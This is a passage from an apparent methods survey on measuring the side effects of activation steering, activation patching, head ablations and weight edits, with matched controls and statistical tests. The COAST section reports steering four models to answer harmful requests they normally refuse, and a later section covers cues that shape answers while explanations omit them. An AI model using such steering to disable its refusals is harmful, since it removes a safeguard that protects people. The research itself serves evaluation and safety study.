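The affected behaviour may also have no chance to appear in neutral text. For example, a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests may predict the next word of a Wikipedia article much as before. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found this problem for many of the behaviours they studied, and wrote prompts in which each group of behaviours could appear.

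Sadeghi and Becker's measure covers one prediction per sentence, but a model writing an answer makes hundreds, each of which depends on those before it. If an intervention gives every token an independent 0.5% chance of going wrong, a 500-token answer has a 92% chance of containing at least one error. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that the size of the shift also varied within an answer and was largest in the first few generated tokens, especially on harmful prompts. A model typically begins to refuse or comply in those first tokens.

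Researchers can score whole answers instead. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has the steered model write a response, then measures how improbable its tokens are, on average, under the unsteered model. This can expose text that becomes incoherent after a few sentences. But a fluent false answer may score well, and the measure also penalises any intended change that is unlikely under the unsteered model.

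KL divergence on the target prompts has the same problem, because it counts the target effect as part of the change. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by grouping words into pairs that differ only in the target concept. Suppose a model continues "He is my" with "father" at 40%, "mother" at 10% and "friend" at 50%, and the aim is to change male words to female ones. An ideal intervention might swap the first two probabilities and leave "friend" alone. The ordinary KL divergence would be 0.42, but it would be zero if we added the probabilities of "father" and "mother" together before comparing. If the intervention instead produced "father" at 10%, "mother" at 20% and "friend" at 70%, the divergence after grouping would be 0.09, because "friend" gained probability. Park and colleagues also compare the ranking of the groups, since it can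 change considerably even when this divergence is low.

### Factual editing and a stricter control set

The history of ROME, the method for editing facts in a model's weights, shows how much a verdict can depend on the control set. Meng and colleagues tested it in 2022 on a dataset of false statements called CounterFact, using three scores. For an edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, they work like this:

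- **Efficacy:** whether the model now finds "Paris" more probable than "Seattle" on the edited statement.
- **Generalisation:** whether it does so on paraphrases of the statement.
- **Specificity:** whether it still finds "Seattle" more probable than "Paris" for other things in Seattle.

On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for generalisation and 75.4% for specificity. The unedited model scored 78.1% for specificity, so the edits appeared to cause little damage.

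However, the specificity prompts did not mention the edited subject. ROME's change to the weights acts most strongly when the model processes that subject, so the edit was unlikely to affect these prompts. In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues introduced CounterFact+, which places a sentence about the edited subject before each specificity prompt. For example, a sentence about the Space Needle would precede a prompt about another Seattle building. The same edits scored much lower on specificity under this test. The researchers also added a score based on KL divergence, which detects shifts in the model's predicted probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

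Later evaluations tested behaviour less closely related to the edited fact. Yang, Sun and colleagues reported in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) that a single edit can sometimes make a model collapse, with large losses on unrelated tasks. Most edits don't cause collapse, so an average over thousands of edits can look good even if a few of them ruin the model. When they applied several edits in sequence, nearly all the methods they examined led to collapse on difficult cases. These results concern changes to weights, which persist across prompts, and a patch that lasts for one run may not carry the same risk.

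### A matrix of side effects

Ong and colleagues replaced the short list of control tasks with a table of 67 behaviours, including giving examples, asking for clarification, showing empathy and refusing risky requests. Each row stands for a behaviour that they steered, and each column for one that they measured. They built the table for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B as follows:

1. They computed a steering vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it.
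2. They kept the vectors that reliably changed their own behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models.
3. For each vector, they found the range of strengths at which the model still wrote coherent text, and chose five strengths within it.
4. They generated four responses at each strength for 96 prompts, covering ambiguous requests, coding, documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.
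5. A separate language model rated each response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
6. For each prompt, they fitted a line through the ratings to see how fast the measured behaviour changed with the strength of steering. The average slope over the prompts is the entry in the table.

An average slope will rarely be exactly zero, even if steering one behaviour has no effect on another. Ong and colleagues therefore compared each average with the variation between prompts:

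$$t_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\hat{\sigma}_{ij}/\sqrt{P}}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the average effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j*, $\hat{\sigma}_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the slopes, and *P* is the number of prompts. A large *t* means the effect is consistent across prompts. But Gemma-3-4B's table required 3,432 tests, and a 5% threshold for each would flag about 172 entries even if no side effects existed. The paper used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged entries to 5%.

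Two other checks suggest that the table contains more than noise. Two versions of the table, each built from a separate half of the prompts, had correlations ranging from 0.73 to 0.86. In a smaller test, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of steering strengths. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the model's initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected nine. A control suite with four or five tasks could easily miss most of these effects.

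Many of the side effects followed one pattern, which accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model. The model either became more elaborate, with more initiative, explanation and examples, or became terser. For instance, steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers lowered its rating for giving examples by 0.92 points. We should expect this side effect if the vector controls brevity, and users who want short answers may not mind it.

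Side effects were also often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so a researcher can't infer a vector's side effects from its similarity to other vectors. The best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

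Ong and colleagues had more success with a forecast that estimates how a vector will change activations a few layers later, then applies probes trained on unsteered text. For the side effects it predicted would be largest, it got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting the size of side effects, which depended mainly on the behaviour being measured. Such a forecast could help researchers decide what to test, but they would still need to run the tests.

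The table depends on a language model's ratings. A second model's ratings agreed closely with them, but a human rater's ordering of the responses met the researchers' standard of agreement on only four of 15 prominent behaviours. The researchers also excluded steering strengths that made the text degenerate, so the table covers only side effects at usable strengths.

### The cost of moving in different directions

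Researchers can also try to limit damage when they choose an intervention. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called COAST, which penalizes some movements in activation space more than others of the same length.

Let *h* be the original vector and *d* the steering direction, both scaled to length one. The researcher sets α, the alignment that the new vector *x* must have with *d*. Many vectors meet this requirement, and COAST looks for the one with the lowest cost:

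$$\min_x\ (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x\| = 1,\ \ d^\top x = \alpha$$

The matrix Σ comes from activations on a reference set of text. It records how strongly the model uses each direction and which directions it uses together. Suppose two directions vary independently around zero, and the average squared activation is 9 along the first and 1 along the second. Moving by 0.2 then gives a penalty of 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 along the first and 0.04 along the second. COAST therefore allows a somewhat longer move if it is mostly along directions with low penalties.

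If changes of the same size do equal damage in every direction, the best solution is to rotate *h* towards *d* until the alignment is right, which is an older method called Slerp. COAST starts from Slerp's solution and improves it in small steps, keeping the length of *h* and its alignment with *d* fixed.

Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. They measured the target effect as the share of these requests that the models answered, and the damage as lost accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 examples each. They report that their method had up to 20% higher accuracy than simple vector addition at the same success rate, and up to 30% higher success than another method that rotates activations. Its gains over Slerp were much smaller. The table shows averages over all steering strengths, in per cent.

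| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |

COAST did better on both measures in two models and slightly worse on both in Qwen. Slerp also keeps the vector's length fixed, so most of the advantage over simple addition probably comes from the fixed length and not from weighting the directions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST sometimes did worse because its steps were too large.

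They also found that Qwen's accuracy fell as the modelled cost rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. But they compared interventions of different strengths, and stronger steering would probably raise the cost and lower accuracy even if Σ weighted the directions badly. A better test would compare interventions of the same strength that differ only in direction.

Another limitation is that Σ assigns high penalties to directions that the reference text uses often or strongly. A direction that matters only in rare emergencies would get a low penalty, even though disturbing it could do serious harm. Nguyen and colleagues let researchers give chosen features more weight, but the researchers must first know which features need protection.

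### Combining effect and damage in one score

Researchers often want a single number for choosing between interventions. Let *T* be the target effect and *D* the damage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose patch A has a high *T* and a high *D*, while patch B is lower on both.

| | Patch A | Patch B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | 0.90 | 0.45 | A |
| *D* | 0.50 | 0.05 | B |
| *T* − *D* | 0.40 | 0.40 | Neither |
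| *T* / *D* | 1.8 | 9 | B |
| Harmonic mean of *T* and 1 − *D* | 0.64 | 0.61 | A |

The difference, *T* − *D*, gives equal weight to a point of damage and a point of effect. The researcher can weight damage differently by using *T* − λ*D*. Patch A scores higher if λ is below 1, and patch B does if λ is above 1.

The ratio can be high even when the intervention achieves almost nothing, as long as the damage is small. A patch with *T* = 0.02 and *D* = 0.001 scores 20, more than twice the score of patch B. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses an inverted version, the KL shift divided by the size of the effect, with a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. An intervention with almost no effect can then get a high or low score depending on that constant and a little noise.

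The harmonic mean, which Canby and colleagues use for reliability, avoids this problem. It still has an exchange rate between *T* and *D*, but the rate is less visible and changes with their values.

Setting separate limits for the target effect and the side effects makes explicit what a researcher will accept. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) accepts an intervention only if its target error, average off-target change and overall size each stay below a limit set in advance. If *D* must be at most 0.10, only patch B passes, and if *T* must be at least 0.80, only patch A does. Neither patch meets both requirements, though a combined score would still have ranked one above the other.

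No single value of λ suits every claim. λ should be zero if the claim is only that a site matters for a behaviour. If the claim is that the site serves only that behaviour, no value of λ is right, because a large *T* can't make up for one clear and specific side effect. An engineer might set λ according to how harmful errors would be, but that value would differ between a tool that suggests film titles and one that checks drug doses.

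### Curves over intervention strength

A single pair of *T* and *D* describes an intervention at one strength. A patch can also vary in strength if the researcher adds only a fraction γ of the difference between the source and base activations:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \gamma\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose she tries patches A and B at several strengths and gets the following invented results.

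| Strength γ | Patch A: *T* | Patch A: *D* | Patch B: *T* | Patch B: *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Patch A at a quarter of its full strength has a larger effect and does less damage than patch B at full strength. She can use patch A at that lower strength, so it no longer matters much that the scoring rules disagree at full strength. If the curves crossed, she could report which patch is better at low damage and which is better at high damage.

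The curve also helps her judge what causes the effect. If *T* rises well before *D*, most of the target effect doesn't depend on the damage she measured. If *T* stays near zero until the model starts to fail at everything, general disruption becomes a more plausible explanation. A score averaged over all strengths can't distinguish these cases.

Steering directions can also be compared at equal damage. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each direction until its off-target KL reached a fixed budget, then compared the target effects. For sentiment, a direction between the best probe and the difference of averages had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference of averages. That advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts for probing and steering, so the result depended on the texts as well as the budget. Park and colleagues instead compared off-target change at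 each level of the target concept's probability.

A straight line can sometimes approximate the full curve. Ong and colleagues rejected a straight line for 12% to 23% of the sets of responses they tested, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but curves fit only slightly better. However, they had already excluded the intervention strengths that ruined the text, and damage may rise much faster at those strengths.

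### Showing that damage is small

Suppose a patch breaks the model's answers to eight of 100 control prompts and corrects four others, for a net loss of 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 11. The loss is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of 10 points, so they don't show that the patch is harmless. With fewer prompts, a significant result would be even less likely, and the patch would look safer only because the researcher had collected less evidence.

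A researcher can instead use an equivalence test to check whether the change is small enough to ignore. She first sets a margin, such as 3 percentage points in either direction. She then runs two tests, one to rule out a loss of 3 points or more and the other to rule out a gain of that size. At the 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

For the 100 prompts, this interval runs from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 9.7, so the test is inconclusive. Suppose she then tests 2,500 new prompts and the patch breaks 110 answers and corrects 75. The net loss is 1.4 points, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 2.3. She can now conclude that the patch does some damage, but less than her margin.

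The margin for acceptable change on a control task should depend on the claim. If a researcher claims that a direction has no other role, large improvements on the task count against the claim as much as large losses do, so the margin should limit change in both directions. An engineer who cares only about harm can test for losses alone. Both should set the margin before they see the data. Floor and ceiling effects can make a change look smaller than it is.

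Some researchers check whether a steering vector is safe by measuring its similarity to the refusal direction. Across about 50 vectors per model, Ong and colleagues found correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal. The data ruled out the moderate positive correlation that a useful safety check would need. But an equivalence test failed to show that the correlation was within 0.2 of zero, so they did not claim that no relationship exists.

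The same caution applies to their table of side effects, where they treated non-significant entries as zero. Their design could typically detect effects no smaller than 0.10 to 0.12 points, so a zero means they detected no effect, though a smaller one may exist.

Researchers should also report the worst result among their control tasks, but it tends to exaggerate the damage. If a patch harms none of 20 tasks, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the largest apparent loss will still average about 5.6 points. Retesting the worst task on new prompts removes this bias. Alternatively, researchers can widen the confidence intervals to account for the number of tasks.

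*Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides bounds that researchers can use for any score between 0 and 1. Its experiments concern fidelity and recovery, but its procedure also handles scores for which smaller is better, so it can apply to damage. In the simplest version, the true average θ of a score with sample average $\hat{\theta}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{\theta} - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

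with probability at least 1 − δ, where *n* is the number of independent tests. If a patch breaks 2% of answers on 1,000 control prompts, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 6.3%. This bound is loose because it assumes so little about the score. For a simple count of broken answers, an exact binomial interval gives about 3.1%.

The formula assumes that the researcher fixed *n* in advance. If she checks the result repeatedly and stops as soon as the damage looks low enough, she needs a confidence sequence, a set of bounds that hold at every sample size at once. Confidence sequences that adapt to the variation in the data can require far fewer samples. In one experiment, an adaptive sequence needed 102 samples to certify that a circuit recovered at least 90% of a behaviour, compared with 1,875 for the simpler version.

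An evaluator can sample more heavily where failures seem likely, then weight the results so that the average is still correct for the original population. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* found this more useful for discovering failures than for certifying good performance. In one case, certification took 131 samples with this method and 64 with ordinary sampling.

KL divergence has no upper limit, so researchers would have to cap it before using these bounds, and the cap would hide how severe the worst shifts are. They can count severe failures separately. If none occur in 300 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on their rate is still about 1%, or 10,000 failures per million prompts. Lowering the bound below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a severe failure.

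## Controls that separate a specific effect from general disruption

When an intervention causes little measured damage, general disruption is a less likely explanation of its target effect, but still a possible one, because the control tasks may miss the damage. A researcher can test this explanation more directly by comparing the intervention with an equally disruptive one that lacks the claimed content. Suppose she claims that a steering vector makes a model refuse requests because the vector represents harm. If a random vector of the same length makes the model refuse just as often, her result is poor evidence for the claim.

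The random vector is a matched control, an intervention that resembles the original in some respects but lacks the claimed content. Controls differ in which properties they match, so they test different rival explanations.

| The control matches | Example | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A random direction of the same length | Any push of this size has the effect | Most random directions may barely affect the output |
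| Layer | Random heads from the same layers | Any heads in these layers have the effect | The chosen heads may matter for every task |
| Activation geometry | A random direction along which activations vary a lot | Any direction that the model uses heavily has the effect | The effect may come from the data used to find the direction |
| Output disruption | A random direction with the same off-target KL | Any push that disturbs other text this much has the effect | The effect may come from the data used to find the direction |
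| Fitting procedure | A direction fitted to the same data with scrambled labels | The data and the procedure produce the effect without the labels | The scrambled direction may keep some of the claimed content |

Controls lower in the table are usually harder to beat, but the order is not strict, because each of them leaves something unmatched.

### Equal size and equal layers

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a direction that affects whether a model declines to answer. As a control, pushing the activations by the same amount in random directions caused no clear systematic change in abstention. The effect therefore depends on the direction, not just on the size of the push.

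This random-direction control is a fairly weak test. In a space with *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Activation vectors in Qwen3-4B, one of the models studied, have 2,560 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.02, which matches the value the paper reports. A random direction is thus nearly perpendicular to the abstention direction and to directions for uncertainty or politeness. Either of those might affect abstention as strongly as the abstention direction does, and the control would not reveal it.

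A size-matched control is more informative when size is the main rival explanation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) added a concept vector at one place in a text and tested whether the model could report where. A model could succeed by detecting any large disturbance. But when the study added random directions of equal size, in 180,000 trials per model, Qwen named the right place in 0.84% of trials, Llama in 6.71% and Gemma in none. These rates were far below those for concept vectors. The models also reported a disturbance no more often than when nothing was added.

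Researchers need to draw random controls many times to know how much their results vary. *DV-Lens* (2026) edits selected columns of a model's weight matrices and compares each edit with an equally large edit to the same number of other columns, chosen at random. Edits to the selected columns had an average success rate of 30.82%, compared with 3.13% for the control. However, the study drew the random columns only once for each setting, so its results do not show how much the control's success rate would vary between draws.

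Scores can vary widely between random control sets. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) examines sets of 100 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. Random sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84 on its measure of how well a set can steer the model. Comparing the selected heads with only one random set could have made them look much better or much worse than chance. None of the selected sets reliably beat their layer-matched controls on this measure.

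If *k* of *B* random draws do at least as well as the intervention under test, the usual estimate of the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 20 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which occurs when the intervention beats all of them. The minimum falls to about 0.004 with 250 draws and 0.001 with 1,000.

### Head ablations in GPT-2 small

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang (2026) used 1,000 draws to study copying in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, as in "river chair apple stone. river chair apple", where the right next word is "stone". Huang zeroed one head at a time and measured the fall in the right word's log-probability in nats. A fall of 0.1 nats lowers the probability by about 10%.

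Huang used half of the 200 prompts to select the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to measure those effects again. Measuring on fresh prompts removes the bias from picking the largest of 144 effects. The bias was probably small here, since the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974.

On the held-out prompts, ablating one of the selected heads lowered the right word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats, which reduces its probability by about a third. For sets of five random heads, the average drop was 0.029 nats. Four of the selected heads were in the first two layers, where heads might matter more because every later layer builds on them, so a second control used random heads from the same layers. The drop there was only 0.051 nats. No random draw in either group reached 0.412 nats, so p = 0.001 in both comparisons.

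These results show that the selected heads matter more for copying than most heads do, but not that they matter more for copying than for other tasks. Huang therefore ablated the same heads on simple sums, such as "Q: 7+5=", and subtracted the arithmetic loss from the copying loss. The difference was only 0.139 nats, from which we can work out the arithmetic loss:

$$0.412 - 0.139 = 0.273 \text{ nats}$$

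The same calculation for random heads gives 0.029 − 0.011 = 0.018. Intervening on the selected heads therefore damaged arithmetic, a task Huang had not used to select them, about 15 times as much as intervening on random heads. The damage to arithmetic was about two-thirds as large as the damage to copying.

The remaining difference of 0.139 was only weak evidence that the effect was specific to copying, because 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger experiment, planned in advance, with 500 prompts per task. The copying loss again exceeded that of both sets of controls, but the difference between copying and arithmetic fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

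Huang also repeated the original procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, where the selected heads did pass the specificity test. The arithmetic losses in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| Average loss in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Copying, random heads in the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
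| Arithmetic, selected heads | 0.273 | 0.094 |
| Arithmetic, random heads | 0.018 | 0.057 |
| Copying minus arithmetic, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| p-value for this difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In DistilGPT2, intervening on the selected heads damaged arithmetic little more than intervening on random heads did. If Huang had compared only copying losses, the two models would have looked similar, with p = 0.001 in each.

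### Floors, ceilings and misplaced ablations

GPT-2 small got none of the sums right even before the ablations, so its accuracy on arithmetic could not fall. If Huang had measured accuracy, this floor effect would have made any drop in copying look perfectly specific.

The copying task had the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. The model's top answer was right on 99.5% of prompts, although the average log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a typical probability of only about 44%. A loss of 0.412 nats would lower that to 29%, which might still be higher than the probability of any other word. Accuracy could therefore have changed little or not at all, even if an ablation made the model much less confident.

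Huang used log-probability because it can change at both extremes, but the sums are still not a good control task. The average log-probability of a right answer was −7.44, a probability of about 0.06%, so the model had almost no addition ability for an ablation to damage. The drop of 0.273 nats might reflect a change in which numbers the model predicts after an equals sign. It is evidence that the selected heads affect more than copying, but not that they help with arithmetic. A task that the model usually but not always gets right would be a better control.

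Huang also found an error in how an existing program ablated heads. An attention block multiplies each head's output $z_h$ by a matrix $W_h$ and adds the results:

$$\text{Attention}(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_h z_h$$

The program set a head-sized slice of this sum to zero, which removed a small part of what all 12 heads contributed. To ablate one head, it should have set that head's $z_h$ to zero before the sum. The correlation between the effects of the wrong and the correct ablations was 0.057, and the two lists of the top five heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

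A matched control would not expose this mistake, because the researcher would ablate the random heads in the same wrong way. Huang's program therefore checks, before any experiment, that an ablation zeroes the requested head's output and no other head's. Huang did not test whether using average activations instead of zeros would change the results.

### Splitting a patch's effect by its source

Activation patching allows a different kind of control, because a researcher can choose two source runs that differ only in the content the patched activations are claimed to carry. If patching from either run has the same effect, that content makes no difference.

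Eftekharizadeh used this idea to study whether a model's explanation draws on the cue that caused its answer. Before each multiple-choice question, he placed a sentence in which a domain expert recommended a wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the expert. He then showed the model an answer naming the recommended option and asked why it had chosen it.

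One experiment, on Qwen3-1.7B, patched activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained the answer. One source run contained the original cue, *X*, and another contained a cue that recommended a different wrong option, *X′*. If $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_{X'}$ are the effects of the two patches, they split into a part that any source produces and a part that depends on the source's identity:

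$$G = \frac{\Delta_{X'} + \Delta_X}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2}$$

On his scale, 1 is the effect of changing the cue in the prompt itself. The patch with the original cue scored 0.194 and the patch with the other cue scored 0.189, so *G* is about 0.19 and *C* is about −0.003. Almost none of the effect depended on which option the expert had recommended. Without the second patch, the first score could be mistaken for evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

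Most of this generic effect came from misaligned prompts. They had different lengths, so the patch inserted activations from the cue's words at the positions of unrelated words. Eftekharizadeh fixed this by comparing against a neutral sentence of equal length. *G* then fell to −0.005 and *C* to −0.001, and both confidence intervals included zero.

He also tried a source run in which the expert recommended a nonexistent option. This made *G* about ten times as large, at −0.053, while *C* stayed near zero. A strange source can therefore have a substantial effect even if the explanation does not depend on which option the cue named. In the corrected experiment, the interval for *C* still allowed a content-dependent effect about 2% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

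### Directions fitted to scrambled labels

Eftekharizadeh also looked for directions that represent which option the cue named, fitting them to the changes in activations when the cue switched options. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions explained about 95% of the variation in these changes on held-out items. He then erased the activations' component along the relevant direction and measured the effect on the explanation.

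The effect was only 0.28% as large as that of changing the cue, but it was the largest cue effect from these directions in any of his models, and its confidence interval excluded zero. He compared it with two controls. One was a random direction that matched the geometry of the activations, so it tended to lie along directions in which they vary a lot. The other was a direction fitted by the same procedure after he scrambled the option labels separately for each item.

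The geometry-matched direction did not reproduce the effect, and moved the output 0.07% the other way on average. But the directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had required the upper confidence limit of this share to be below 50%, so the result failed this test. With only the geometry-matched control, he might have reported that the effect was specific to the cue.

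Before comparing the effects of interventions, a researcher needs to check how much each one changed the activations. Erasing the component of a vector *h* along a unit vector *v* changes *h* by $|h \cdot v|$, the length of that component. If *h* is (3, 0.5), for example, erasing its component along the first axis changes it by 3, while erasing the one along the second changes it by only 0.5.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical edits with scrambled labels were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the cue edits, so a difference in size does not explain the failure. The scrambled directions came from the same activation changes as the cue directions. They may have captured something that happens whenever the cue changes, whichever options are involved, or stayed partly aligned with the cue directions.

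Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested later, did pass. This test replaced the component along the cue direction with its value under the other cue, instead of erasing it. The replacement had 0.047% of the effect of changing the cue, and the scrambled directions reproduced only 16% to 23% of the replacement's effect. However, the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those with scrambled labels and 12 times as large as those along geometry-matched directions.

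This difference in edit size could account for much of the apparent specificity. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, equally large edits along scrambled directions would have reproduced roughly 40% to 65% of the effect, around the 50% limit. Eftekharizadeh did not test this.

### Equal length is not equal disruption

A researcher can easily give a control steering vector the same length as the original, but a model's output may be far more sensitive to movement along one direction than another. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore matches the control to the original by off-target KL, the average shift in output probabilities on unrelated text.

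Let *v* be a direction of length one, *c* the strength of steering, *K* the off-target KL and *s* the score for the target behaviour. If *c* is small, then

$$K \approx \frac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad \Delta s \approx c\, v^\top \nabla s$$

*F* is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small movements in each direction. KL divergence is zero without steering and cannot be negative, so it has no linear term and *K* depends on the square of *c*. The gradient $\nabla s$ points in the direction that raises the score fastest.

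Suppose that $v^\top F v$ is 0.2 for one direction and 0.002 for another. At a strength of 1, the first has a *K* of 0.1 and the second has a *K* of 0.001. The second needs a strength of 10 to cause as much disruption as the first. A researcher who used vectors of equal length would therefore be comparing a disruptive intervention with a much less disruptive one.

Solving the first equation for *c* and substituting it into the second gives

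$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2K}\,\frac{v^\top \nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}}$$

Once *K* is fixed, the directions differ only in how much they change the target behaviour for a given amount of disruption elsewhere. Luo and colleagues used this formula to justify the method, but not to set the strengths. For each direction, they measured *K* on neutral prompts and adjusted *c* until *K* was between 0.09 and 0.11, without using the target behaviour to choose the strength.

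They applied this test to a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. They had computed the vector by contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the differences in activations between paired examples with and without a behaviour. On 128 test items, it raised the logit difference between the two possible answers by an average of 4.23. They compared this with 320 directions from each of three families:

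- **Isotropic:** random directions with no preference for any part of activation space.
- **PCA:** random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations varied most.
- **Sign-randomised:** directions computed from the same pairs as the steering vector, but with the order of examples reversed at random within each pair.

| Control | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the steering vector |
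|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The p-values include a correction for testing three families of directions. Luo and colleagues set a significance threshold of 0.01 in advance. The average effect met it against the isotropic and PCA directions but not against the sign-randomised ones.

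Their full test also required the steering vector to beat the controls on the items where it worked worst, and it failed this part against all three families of controls. The seventh-lowest effect among the 128 items was −1.5, so steering moved some answers the wrong way. The researchers had not established how easily this part of the test could detect a real difference, so they treat the result as a failure to show specificity, not as evidence that the effect is general.

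A later study, with 512 items and 999 draws per family, checked that a steering vector could pass the full test. A vector meant to make the model continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one meant to reduce toxicity passed only in DeepSeek. These three passes depended on the assumption that either order within a pair would be equally likely if the labels carried no information. All three failed under a cautious analysis that allowed small departures from this assumption.

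### Why scrambled directions can still point at the target

After seeing the results of the first test, Luo and colleagues measured how closely each control was aligned with the steering vector. The four sign-randomised directions with the largest effects had outperformed the steering vector because they closely resembled it, with cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93.

Suppose a researcher computes a steering vector by averaging the differences from 100 pairs. Each difference has a length of 1, with a component of 0.6 along a direction *u* that all the pairs share and a component of 0.8 along a direction peculiar to that pair. In the average, the shared component stays at 0.6, while the others mostly cancel and leave about 0.8/√100 = 0.08. The steering vector therefore points almost entirely along *u*.

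If she reverses the order in half the pairs or so at random, the shared components mostly cancel too. The typical remainder is 0.6/√100 = 0.06 along *u* and 0.08 in other directions, so the scrambled vector is only about a sixth as long as the steering vector. But its typical cosine similarity with *u* is

$$\frac{0.06}{\sqrt{0.06^2 + 0.08^2}} = 0.6$$

which can be positive or negative. When she rescales the scrambled vector to the same length or the same off-target KL, she also enlarges the part that still points along *u*. More pairs would not help, because with 10,000 of them both remainders would be ten times smaller and the cosine would still be 0.6.

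Luo and colleagues derive a general form of this result. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair *i*, the spread of the cosines is approximately

$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\text{mean of }(d_i \cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{\text{mean of }\|d_i\|^2}}$$

For the vector they tested, *A* was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577, compared with 0.014 for the isotropic directions in the original test. They also simulated sign-randomised directions for 21 combinations of dataset and layer from two related series of Qwen models. The standard deviations ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, so the problem was common, at least in these models.

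The p-value remains valid despite alignment, because its validity depends on whether the labels within a pair are interchangeable. But if the control still points largely in the same direction, a researcher who expects it to contain none of the claimed content will read too much into a failure. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting *A* and the distribution of cosines, neither of which requires another run of the model.

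The measured effects followed a similar pattern. The table groups the directions from all three families by their cosine similarity with the steering vector.

| Average cosine with the steering vector | Average effect | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
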